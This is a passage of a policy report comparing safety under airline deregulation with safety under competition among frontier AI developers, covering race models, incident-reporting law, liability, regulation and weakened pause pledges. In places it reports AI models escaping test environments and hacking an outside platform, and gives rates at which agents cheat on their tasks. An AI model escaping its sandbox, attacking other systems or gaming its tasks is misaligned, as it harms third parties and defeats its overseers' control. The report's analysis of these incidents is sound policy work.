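Cheaper computing power makes identical developers safer when θ is low and more dangerous when it is high. Jensen and colleagues found that evenly matched developers still invest heavily in safety when θ is low, but cut corners to keep up with each other when it is high.

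A large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can be careful without falling behind. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely, even if it goes to a developer somewhat more concerned about safety than its rivals. Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for many combinations of parameter values but did not prove them in general.

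*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines a market in which one AI developer supplies a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. Accidents like bad legal advice cost these firms money, and further safety training reduces accidents without making the model less useful. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals.

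Competition then leads each firm to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Suppose five firms sell close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), and doubling safety training halves the cost of accidents. Tsoy's formulas imply that each firm aims for 1.9 times the safety training that would maximise the industry's total profit. But this target is about 20 percent lower than it would be with only two firms, because each firm sells less.

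The AI developer may invest too little, since its fees capture only part of the benefit to its customers. The model has only one such developer, so it does not directly test whether competition between developers would help. It also excludes catastrophic risks. A travel agency can notice that a chatbot gives bad advice and pay for a better one, but it has little reason to pay more for one that is slightly less likely to cause a global disaster. Safety work that makes a chatbot more reliable could therefore help a developer sell it, while work that reduces catastrophic risk could slow the developer down.

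## Whether the transport findings carry over to AI developers

After 1978, airlines competed on price, but three conditions limited the harm this could do. Crashes were public, the FAA enforced minimum standards, and even the worst crash killed hundreds of people rather than millions. If the checks on AI developers are weaker, the airlines' good safety record is weaker evidence of how those developers will behave.

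### Counting accidents

An airline cannot hide a crash. Rose cites a count of front-page stories in The New York Times in the year to September 1989. The newspaper ran 51 stories on the dangers of commercial jets, or 138 per 1,000 deaths, and 7 on cancer, or 0.02 per 1,000 deaths. Official statistics also include some accidents that hurt nobody.

AI incidents are harder to count. A statement from the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), mentions dozens of recent cases in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that the legal definitions of a reportable incident leave out many such events. The EU's definition covers mainly harm that has already happened, such as a death or serious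 damage to property. In California, loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. Deception by a model can count without causing harm, but only if the model deceives its developer to escape controls and this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York has adopted California's definition.

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California decided the event did not meet the injury threshold for reporting. Under the same threshold, an airline would not have had to report the Lion Air flight that survived an MCAS failure the day before the fatal crash.

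Developers may also miss incidents themselves. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38 percent of incidents. They also found no widely used system for recording AI near misses. Researchers therefore cannot yet compare AI accident rates with their earlier trend, as they did for airlines, and a developer could cut its safety work for years without any change in the public figures.

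### What a crash costs an airline

In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988) measured how investors and passengers respond to fatal accidents. According to Rose, they studied 74 accidents from 1962 to 1985. In the 62 with passengers on board, the airline's shares fell by an average of 1.3 percent on the first trading day and 1.5 percent over two days, a loss of about $12 million in 1990 dollars. The fall was statistically significant but small compared with the accidents' total cost to society. For example, if a crash kills 50 people and society values preventing each death at $2 million, the deaths alone cost $100 million.

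Borenstein and Zimmerman found that before deregulation, airlines lost almost no passengers after a crash. For 13 accidents after deregulation, from 1978 to 1985, they estimated that the airline lost 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic, spread over four months but mostly in the first two. This fits the idea that competition makes it easier for customers to leave an unsafe firm.

The estimate is very imprecise, however, because it was at best marginally significant. If an estimate of 12 percent only just reaches significance at the 5 percent level, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0 to 24 percent. The true loss could be anywhere from nothing to almost a quarter of a month's traffic.

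The traffic and share-price figures are also hard to reconcile. Rose puts the implied revenue loss at more than $100 million. Moses and Savage report the same study as finding about $40 million in lost demand and a $4.5 million fall in share value, presumably in the prices of an earlier year. Either way, the lost revenue was eight or nine times the fall in share value. An airline saves little by flying with more empty seats, so investors who expected such a loss should have marked the shares down much further. Rival airlines also gained hardly any passengers, which would mean that most people who avoided the airline chose not to fly at all, and Rose doubted that they did.

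Even a precise estimate would be hard to interpret. Passengers may learn little about an airline from a single crash, so they might reasonably ignore it but still abandon an airline they knew to be reckless. In that case, fear of losing passengers could keep every airline careful, and researchers would rarely see passengers leave. But passengers might equally be ignoring safety. Scheraga and Ornstein take the pessimistic view in *Market forces and airline safety*. They found large movements in share prices after accidents, but attributed them to short-term trading and concluded that these movements gave airlines no direct motive to improve safety.

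The heaviest market penalty followed a regulator's action. After an American Airlines DC-10 crashed at Chicago in May 1979, shares in its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, fell by about 10 percent in four days, then by another 10 percent when the FAA grounded every DC-10. Shares in other airlines that flew the plane fell by 2.9 percent when it was grounded, while shares in airlines without DC-10s did not react. Passengers imposed a much smaller penalty. A study of 18 routes found no systematic avoidance of the DC-10 in the six months after the crash. After another DC-10 crash in 1989, about a third of the passengers who would have booked the plane avoided it for two weeks, but bookings had nearly recovered by the eighth week.

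Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for AI developers. Their customers can often switch to a rival's model more easily than a traveller can change airlines, so the penalty for a failure that affects customers could be larger. But customers have little reason to leave over a failure that harms only other people, such as a model breaking into someone else's computers. Investors' reactions are also harder to measure, because private companies have no daily share price and Google's share price also reflects its other businesses.

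### Liability and insurance

Airlines insure against most of the direct costs of a crash, which weakens the incentive to avoid one unless premiums rise afterwards. Rose reports that Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found such a rise. In the five years after an accident caused by pilot error, an airline paid extra liability premiums totalling about 90 percent of one year's premium, or 18 percent a year if spread evenly. Including insurance on the aircraft, the increase cost about $10 million, a third to a half of the fall in the airline's share value. Insurers therefore charged individual airlines for their mistakes, contrary to Moses and Savage's view that premiums mostly reflect the whole industry's record.

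AI developers face less certain liability. California's main law on frontier developers, Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025 without liability provisions found in earlier proposals (Winshell, 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*). Victims can still sue under ordinary law, but they may struggle to prove who was responsible when one company trained the model, another built a product on it and a third used the product. Maria Basso of the World Economic Forum told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that responsibility has to be shared because there is no single clear line of responsibility.

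A newer California law, SB 813, creates government-approved bodies that can audit AI systems. According to Felix Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), an audit is relevant to a developer's liability if someone later sues, but does not settle it. Audits are voluntary, and the criteria for approving auditors are not due until May 2027. Such audits could eventually help insurers distinguish careful developers from careless ones. Insurers can currently estimate the cost of common failures, such as wrong answers to customers, but they have no accident history from which to price a catastrophe.

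### Minimum standards

The FAA certified aircraft and pilots before they flew and could ground them afterwards. Its standards stayed in force even when inspections weakened. Frontier AI developers now face three sets of rules, from the EU, California and the US federal government. None of them combines published technical standards with regular inspection the way airline regulation does.

The EU has the strongest legal powers. Under its AI Act, developers of the most advanced models must address risks including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order changes, according to Gao's (高) *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Yicai, 2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's market access and fine its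 developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

A fine of three percent of a year's turnover is about eleven days' revenue. If skipping a test let a developer launch a valuable model a month early, the fine alone might not deter it. The power to take a model off the market is a greater threat, as the grounding of the DC-10 was for McDonnell Douglas.

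*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit has 36 staff. There are few frontier developers, and dividing the staff among eight companies would give each 4.5, slightly more than the four FAA inspectors per airline in 1978. But the FAA's inspectors could compare an engine with a detailed maintenance schedule, whereas the Commission's staff have to judge systems that even their makers do not fully understand. The staff also depend on developers for information. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog.

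California relies more on disclosure. SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, but gives government bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. This approach produces evidence for later rules, but Felix Moses notes that it sets no standard a model must meet before release. A developer under pressure could weaken its framework and still comply by publishing the weaker version.

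On 18 November 2026 the Governor of California released recommendations that would bring the state closer to the FAA's approach. The state would set baseline standards, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. The recommendations are not yet law, and a US Department of Justice task force targets state AI laws, including California's.

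The federal system is the hardest to classify. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 told security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The order also called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days. Lawfare, a legal publication, reports that critics feared a voluntary review would turn into licensing.

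Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and reportedly received approval for a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to licensing, although the order disclaims any such requirement. The think tank strongly criticizes the administration, but the sequence of events supports its view that developers can no longer safely treat the government's requests as optional.

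Its author repeated the argument in Lawfare in October. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered, who could see its terms or whether it limited the sharing of models with other governments. This secrecy weakens the framework's effect on safety investment, because a developer can budget for a test it knows it must pass, but under unpublished criteria it may gain more from good relations with officials than from further safety work. In this respect the system resembles the Civil Aeronautics Board more than the FAA.

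A review that applied to every developer could still reduce the pressure to rush. If all of them had to wait 30 days, a developer that spent those days on testing would not fall behind its rivals. The voluntary framework has this effect only if every close rival takes part, including foreign ones.

### Learning from failures

Aviation has institutions that use one airline's accident to make all the others safer. *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) describes how agencies searched the Atlantic seabed for two years to find the wreckage of an Air France flight lost in 2009, and how regulators turn the findings of such investigations into compulsory changes for the whole industry. This helps explain why accidents kept falling after 1978 even as airlines cut their costs, because an airline that spent nothing on research still benefited from what investigators had learned from other airlines'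 accidents.

In aviation, separate bodies operate, regulate and investigate. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that when one body has several of these roles, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. It cites a proposal to improve the EU's system by creating independent investigators and separating incident reports from questions of liability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points to the confidential reporting system that NASA runs for the FAA. Protecting people who report matters, because pilots reported far fewer near misses once the FAA stopped promising not to punish them.

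Investigators of AI incidents would also need evidence that developers may not keep. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools an agent used. This evidence serves the same purpose as an aircraft's flight recorder, but a crash investigator can usually examine the wreckage too, whereas an AI investigator may have nothing else to examine if the developer has deleted the logs.

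Shared investigation would help less if developers do not know how to fix what investigators find. A mechanic can fix a cracked part by replacing it on every aircraft of that type, but a developer that trains a model not to break out of one test cannot be sure how the model will behave in another. Spending is therefore a poorer measure of safety in AI than in aviation, since a developer could maintain its safety budget while the danger outgrew what that budget could contain.

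Will Hunt's *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, published in 2020 by a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, connects the two fields more directly than any other study. Hunt interviewed experts about whether competition had caused a race to the bottom in aviation's use of AI. He found little evidence of one and some evidence of a long, slow race to the top. Companies were investing in making AI more reliable and easier to understand, but hesitated to use it where a failure could cause a crash. Hunt attributed this partly to the industry's extensive safety regulation. The finding is encouraging for AI in regulated products, but a frontier developer can usually release a model without the certification an aircraft needs. Interviews may also make an industry look safer than it is, and they cannot show how the same companies would behave without the rules.

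### The size of the worst loss

A plane crash harms a limited number of people, so the aviation industry can accept a small accident rate and learn from each failure. A large airline can survive a crash, cover the damages through its insurer and change its procedures. If the most serious warnings about AI are right, one failure could cause more damage than any company could pay for, and might leave nobody able to apply the lesson.

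Suppose a catastrophe would cost society $5 trillion and the developer responsible could pay at most $500 billion before going bankrupt. A test that reduced the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $5 billion to society but only $500 million to the developer. If the test cost $1 billion, the developer would skip it, even if courts held it fully liable and it did not care about being first.

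A good safety record is also less reassuring when the worst outcome is rare. Even if the chance of a catastrophe is 5 percent a year, there is a 60 percent chance of going ten years without one. Airlines had dozens of accidents a year, enough to reveal a large rise in risk within a decade. AI developers could take far too much risk for that long without causing a catastrophe.

### How different the two industries are

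The differences matter least for the reliability that paying customers want. Businesses use models many times a day, so they notice frequent errors much sooner than a passenger could notice poor maintenance. These businesses resemble the airlines that buy aircraft, which Rose describes as knowledgeable and sophisticated customers. A developer whose model leaks data or gives bad legal advice can lose these customers. Tsoy's model implies that competition among such customers can increase their demand for safety.

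However, the market penalty for dangerous aircraft was not strong, even though the buyers were experts. Andrew Chalk studied 19 crashes in which the aircraft was suspect and found that the manufacturer's shares fell by an average of about 4 percent over five days. The DC-10 crash of 1979 probably accounts for much of that fall, and Chalk found no significant effect on Boeing or Lockheed. If airlines did not reliably punish a manufacturer for crashes that killed their own passengers, businesses are unlikely to punish an AI developer for risks to strangers.

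AI regulation is also becoming stricter. Within little more than a year, California passed SB 53, two other states adopted similar frameworks and the EU gained the power to fine developers. Members of Congress have introduced bills on frontier models, including an AI Kill Switch Act. But the EU has also postponed rules for some high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and for others until August 2028.

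The case for a large difference between AI and transport is stronger for harms that would fall on outsiders, happen rarely and take a long time to prevent. Neither customers nor liability gives a developer enough reason to prevent such harms, and a developer that delays may lose the lead. Boeing's rush to compete with the A320neo and biologists' races to publish are closer parallels than airline deregulation, and both give more reason for concern.

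The weak market penalties suggest that regulation and shared learning, and not only the fear of losing passengers, helped keep airlines safe after 1978. The improvement at small commuter airlines after the FAA tightened their rules supports this. Airline deregulation is therefore reasonable evidence that competition can coexist with safety when minimum standards are enforced. It is weak evidence about frontier developers' work on catastrophic risks, for which such standards are still mostly missing.

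### Predictions that could fail

If this reading of the transport evidence is right, several things should happen as competition between AI developers intensifies. Checking some of these predictions would require figures that developers do not now publish, such as how they divide their computing power and how many days they spend on testing.

1. Developers that are short of cash and close behind the leaders will cut safety work first. Low profits went with more accidents mainly at smaller airlines, and race models suggest that a hostile rival close behind has most to gain from a shortcut. The prediction fails if rich leaders cut just as much. Boeing could have afforded more testing of the 737 MAX, so this failure is quite possible.

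2. Work that customers notice, such as preventing wrong answers and data leaks, will keep its funding. Research on rare catastrophes will receive a smaller share of computing power unless it also improves products. The prediction fails if that share holds steady or rises as rivals draw closer.

3. Testing time will shrink before testing budgets do, because money can buy more testers but not more days. To check this, researchers should compare each developer's releases with its own earlier ones, as Rose did with airlines' profits. The prediction fails if a rival's launch makes no difference to the time between the end of training and release.

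4. After an incident that harms only outsiders, a developer's sales will recover within about two months unless a government restricts its models. The prediction fails if customers move to a safer rival and stay there.

5. Binding minimum standards will change the least careful developers most. The FAA's stricter commuter rules of 1978 seem to have worked this way. The prediction fails if careless developers do not improve, or if careful ones cut their own safety work down to the legal minimum.

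6. A compulsory waiting period for all developers will reduce rushed testing more than fines of a few percent of turnover. The prediction fails if developers submit unfinished models to start the clock early, or if they spend the waiting period on improving performance instead of safety.

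## What AI developers have spent and done under competition

No frontier AI developer publishes an audited figure for its safety spending, so outsiders don't know whether it has risen or fallen as a share of total spending. The clearest evidence of how these companies respond to competition is therefore the promises they make and revise. Four of the largest have weakened promises to pause if their models become too dangerous, though some developers have also given up revenue or performance for safety.

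### What outsiders can measure

The simplest measure would be the number of employees who work mainly on safety. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked nine developers for this number in a survey for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Five responded. The only figure in the published answers came from Z.ai, a Chinese developer, which reported "10+" technical staff working on immediate product safety. OpenAI and Anthropic listed their safety teams without giving their sizes. Even a full count would be hard to interpret, because someone who stops a chatbot from giving harmful answers is also improving a product.

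Research papers are easier to count, but companies may publish safety research more freely than work that would help a rival. Suppose a company has 1,000 research projects, 50 of them on safety, and publishes 40 of the safety projects and 160 of the others. Safety then makes up 20 percent of its papers but only 5 percent of its projects. If the company starts publishing less of its other work, safety's share of its papers rises even if it does no more safety research.

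The length of a company's documents is a worse guide to its safety investment. Anthropic's filing for its stock-market launch spends 69,800 words on risks to investors but contains little about the risks to everyone else, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026). A longer system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model, may describe more tests, more failures, or the same tests in more detail.

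Announced sums can also mislead. OpenAI told the institute that its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, would invest at least $1 billion within a year of March 2026, with "AI resilience" as a core focus. This is the first part of a $25 billion commitment that also covers health and curing disease, and OpenAI did not say how the money would be divided. Some of it will pay for independent testing and safety research, but it is not a budget for making OpenAI's own models safer.

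Computing power is probably the best measure of safety investment, because developers must divide the same chips between safety work and training. They rarely disclose the split. The two best-known commitments to spend a set share on safety no longer apply.

### Computing power and testing time

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years for research on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received this computing power and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month.

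The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, not of what it would buy later. If OpenAI used ten times that amount over the four years, keeping the promise in full would have taken only 2 percent of the total. The episode is good evidence that a company under commercial pressure may not keep a voluntary promise, but it is too old to show how OpenAI divides its computing power today.

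Anthropic made a narrower commitment in 2023, when the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) called for using 1 percent of computing power to draw out a model's full abilities when testing for danger. Anthropic dropped that figure in October 2024, explaining that specific methods go out of date. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months of accumulated improvements to six, because the shorter interval had forced teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

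Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but outsiders cannot test it because they lack a record of failures like the one Kennet used to test airlines' longer intervals between engine overhauls.

In the most direct report of shorter testing, the Financial Times wrote in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to examine its latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One tester said that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities had emerged only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Automation can run known tests quickly, but it may not speed up the discovery of dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

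The timing of tests matters as well as their length. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had finished only after many OpenAI teams were using the model. Google DeepMind said it had made minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing and had not mentioned them in the published summary. Neither answer shows that testing had become worse, because the institute has no comparable figures from before competition intensified.

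### Safeguards that depend on rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which describes how it handles severe risks. OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and that it would keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

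The clause permits a cut in safeguards but is not evidence that OpenAI has made one. It does link OpenAI's standards to those of its least careful serious rival. One of the Index's reviewers thought all the developers had this problem, since each could relax its rules if competitors did not follow similar ones. The FAA's rules applied to every airline, so an airline was not allowed to fly with a faulty instrument even if a competitor had done so.

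Anthropic made the most important change. Its original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with plans it expects to carry out regardless of what other developers do, and recommendations for the whole industry that it does not promise to follow if others do not.

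The company gave competition as one of its reasons. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The policy describes a collective action problem in which a careful developer that paused while others continued would let the least careful set the pace and would lose its own ability to do useful safety research.

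But Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that would have applied even without rivals. It had found that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not prove that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer studies ended. Some future safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had described the highest level of protection against model theft as "currently not possible".

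These reasons make it hard to say how much of the change competition caused. A promise to pause until a safeguard is ready delays a company only briefly if the safeguard takes a month to build, but it could stop the company indefinitely if nobody knows how to build it. Anthropic also had a reason to emphasise its rivals' behaviour, since that sounds better than admitting that it wanted to keep growing. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thought that The Wall Street Journal's account of competitive pressure left a lot out but was not wrong. He also reported that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments.

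The new policy still includes two promises to delay. Anthropic will hold back a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also hold one back if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when a developer in the race models has most to gain from cutting safety.

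Anthropic wrote in February that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would pause while careless rivals moved ahead. The change therefore did not cancel a pause already under way and may not have reduced safety spending, but it removed a protection for the public against a future danger.

An earlier revision came closer to affecting current work. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model, and the same month it introduced the safeguards that included this standard. Anthropic argued that few employees could carry out such a theft and that the relevant threats did not depend on it. That may be correct, but when a company redefines a standard just before it has to meet it, outsiders have little way to tell whether it made the change on the merits or to save money.

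The 2026 revision also added requirements that Anthropic publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, have outsiders review the report in some circumstances, and commission a yearly check of whether it followed its own procedures. The revision replaced some limits on Anthropic's behaviour with more disclosure. Anthropic then revised the policy three more times by 26 May 2026, which makes it harder for outsiders to compare its conduct with a fixed standard.

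The Index's reviewers say that Google DeepMind and Meta have also retreated from pledges to pause. Four companies have now behaved similarly, which suggests a common pressure rather than a decision by one company's management, but they share pressures other than competition.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a joint protest. The signers of *The MisAnthropic Statement* say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They also accuse it of quietly weakening its safety pledges while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *AISN #86* (2026).

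The statement adds no data on safety spending. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that its signers disagree about much else, which makes their agreement notable. They include safety researchers and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who wants AI to develop faster. Some, such as Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, also have a commercial interest. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed too, although the institute's Index had ranked Anthropic first in July. His signature is consistent with that ranking, because the company with the best record in an industry can still take unacceptable risks.

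Anthropic's own account of its business supports the charge that it is racing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's filing for investors, finds that Anthropic's central plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Companies have to warn investors about such dangers, so Anthropic may have exaggerated the threat. But the filing shows that Anthropic believes coming second would be very damaging, which is the main assumption of the race models.

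Despite the protest, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest stock-market launch on record. The price might have been higher without the statement, but nobody can measure the difference because the shares had no earlier market price. Now that the shares trade publicly, researchers can study how their price responds to safety incidents, as Borenstein and Zimmerman did with airlines.

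### Costs that developers have accepted

A decision that loses a company money is better evidence of its priorities than a published framework. In early 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help, was too dangerous to release without tight restrictions. It did not release a version with stronger safeguards, Fable 5, to the public until June. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or $5.6 billion a month. If a model brought in a tenth of that, each month of delay would cost about $560 million.

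Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted use of its model, objecting to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Rivals were free to take the work. But the Future of Life Institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all abandoned earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, so Anthropic kept some limits while giving up a broader one.

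Moonshot, a Chinese developer, made a smaller sacrifice with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. The new model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, so the release may not have made the world safer. But Moonshot is trying to catch up with the leading developers, so we might have expected it to keep every point. The sacrifice may have been easier because most customers do not want a model for hacking.

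Developers have also expanded some of their safety work. The Index credits OpenAI with a broader set of tests for dangerous abilities than its rivals, and Meta with more internal and external testing than before. Five of the nine companies have published and updated safety frameworks. Anthropic reports that its 2023 policy led it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. If so, rivalry for a good reputation can raise standards as well as lower them, at least while the cost is modest. Anthropic described the cost of its current safeguards as "reasonable" but expected later ones to be much harder to put in place.

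In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to discuss limits that would apply to both. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise the limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web reports that they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own figures on this measure and offered to work together, but he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate.

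Kaplan also warned that the limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error that can make a model more capable without improving its perplexity. A limit on the wrong measure could therefore redirect an AI race without slowing it. Airlines similarly began competing on service when the CAB fixed their fares.

The exchange is encouraging because a shared limit removes the main objection to slowing down, that rivals would gain. But neither company has given anything up so far. Both had already endorsed the option of a pause, but only if many companies in several countries stopped together on terms that others could verify. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company would let outside evaluators work inside it regardless of what others did, but would slow down only if the industry did.

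### Do laggards and poorer companies do worse?

The Index allows a rough comparison. Its seven reviewers grade companies on 37 indicators, from testing to whistleblower protection, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Gray Swan, a security company, instead measures how AI agents behave. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) reports how often they cheat on their tasks across 25 scenarios.

| Developer | Index grade, December 2025 | Index grade and score, July 2026 | Cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests |
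|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | – |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | – |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | – |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | – |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | – |

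The three companies with the most capable models also have the best safety grades, so companies with less capable models do look worse on safety. But the institute acknowledges that it cannot easily distinguish a company with poor safety from one that discloses little. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it did not return the survey. Reviewers also found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team, so the missing survey was probably not the only reason for its fall.

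Comparing each company with its own earlier grade removes the effect of lasting differences in management, as Rose's method did for airlines. Of the eight companies in both editions, one improved, four declined and three kept the same grade. The decline is less clear than it looks, because the institute added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, that could lower grades even if the companies' conduct had not changed. OpenAI's fall may also be tiny, since its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. Fortune (2025) reported that every company had already received a D or an F in the previous edition for its preparation against existential dangers.

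Cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests depend heavily on the model. Google's two models differ by almost 55 percentage points, more than the gap between OpenAI and xAI. Google's finances and its position in the race cannot explain a difference between its own models. Customers also notice cheating and want it fixed, so a low cheating rate is weak evidence of a developer's work on rare catastrophes.

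Financial weakness does not predict the grades well. Google and Meta are among the world's most profitable companies, yet Google scored below OpenAI and Anthropic, and Meta scored well below all three. Alibaba Cloud's parent company is much larger than Z.ai, but the two scored almost the same. Nine companies are too few to rule out a link, especially as they differ in country, size and openness.

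The contrast between OpenAI and Anthropic is sharper. The Next Web reports that in the third quarter of 2026 OpenAI took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, a margin of about −109 percent. Anthropic's adjusted margin was 11 percent, according to Mowshowitz. OpenAI has a slightly lower grade than Anthropic but the lowest cheating rate in the table, whereas it should be much the worse of the two if thin margins made AI developers careless.

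Rose's formula for airlines is unreliable for comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, because the airlines' margins never varied nearly as much as these two companies' margins differ. It would give a company with OpenAI's margin more than three times the accident rate of one with Anthropic's. An airline that loses money usually has too few paying passengers, whereas OpenAI chooses to spend heavily on computing power for future models, and investors have been willing to pay for it. If investors stopped paying, OpenAI's losses would put more pressure on safety work.

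Anthropic is also under more financial pressure than its margin suggests. In October it had about $131 billion on hand, about a sixth of the roughly $800 billion it had committed to computing costs, so it needs to grow rapidly to pay the rest. Even a rich company can have strong financial reasons not to delay a model.

Anthropic's ownership offers some protection against impatient shareholders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its directors must weigh the public benefit as well as profit, and that its founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. A trust with no financial stake can choose most of the board. These arrangements don't protect Anthropic from a rival that launches first, and its founders may want to beat competitors as much as any investor does.

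Character.AI is the clearest recent case of a failing AI company, but it is weak evidence about the effect of competition. It runs companion chatbots and is not a frontier developer. It announced bankruptcy in October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. The alleged harm came before the bankruptcy, so the case cannot show that financial distress caused the harm. The lawsuits may instead have contributed to the bankruptcy.

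Character.AI then proposed to sell its users' chats, and 42 state attorneys general objected. The company later said users' data would pass to the buyer, except data from accounts of people under 18. These events fit better with the theory that a firm about to close has less reason to protect its reputation.

### What else changed

American politics changed at the same time as competition grew. Anthropic cited an "anti-regulatory political climate" as one reason for dropping its pause commitment. It also warns in its IPO filing that its views on safety could provoke political backlash or disproportionate regulation, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. A company might weaken a public pledge to avoid a quarrel with the government, even if it had no close rival.

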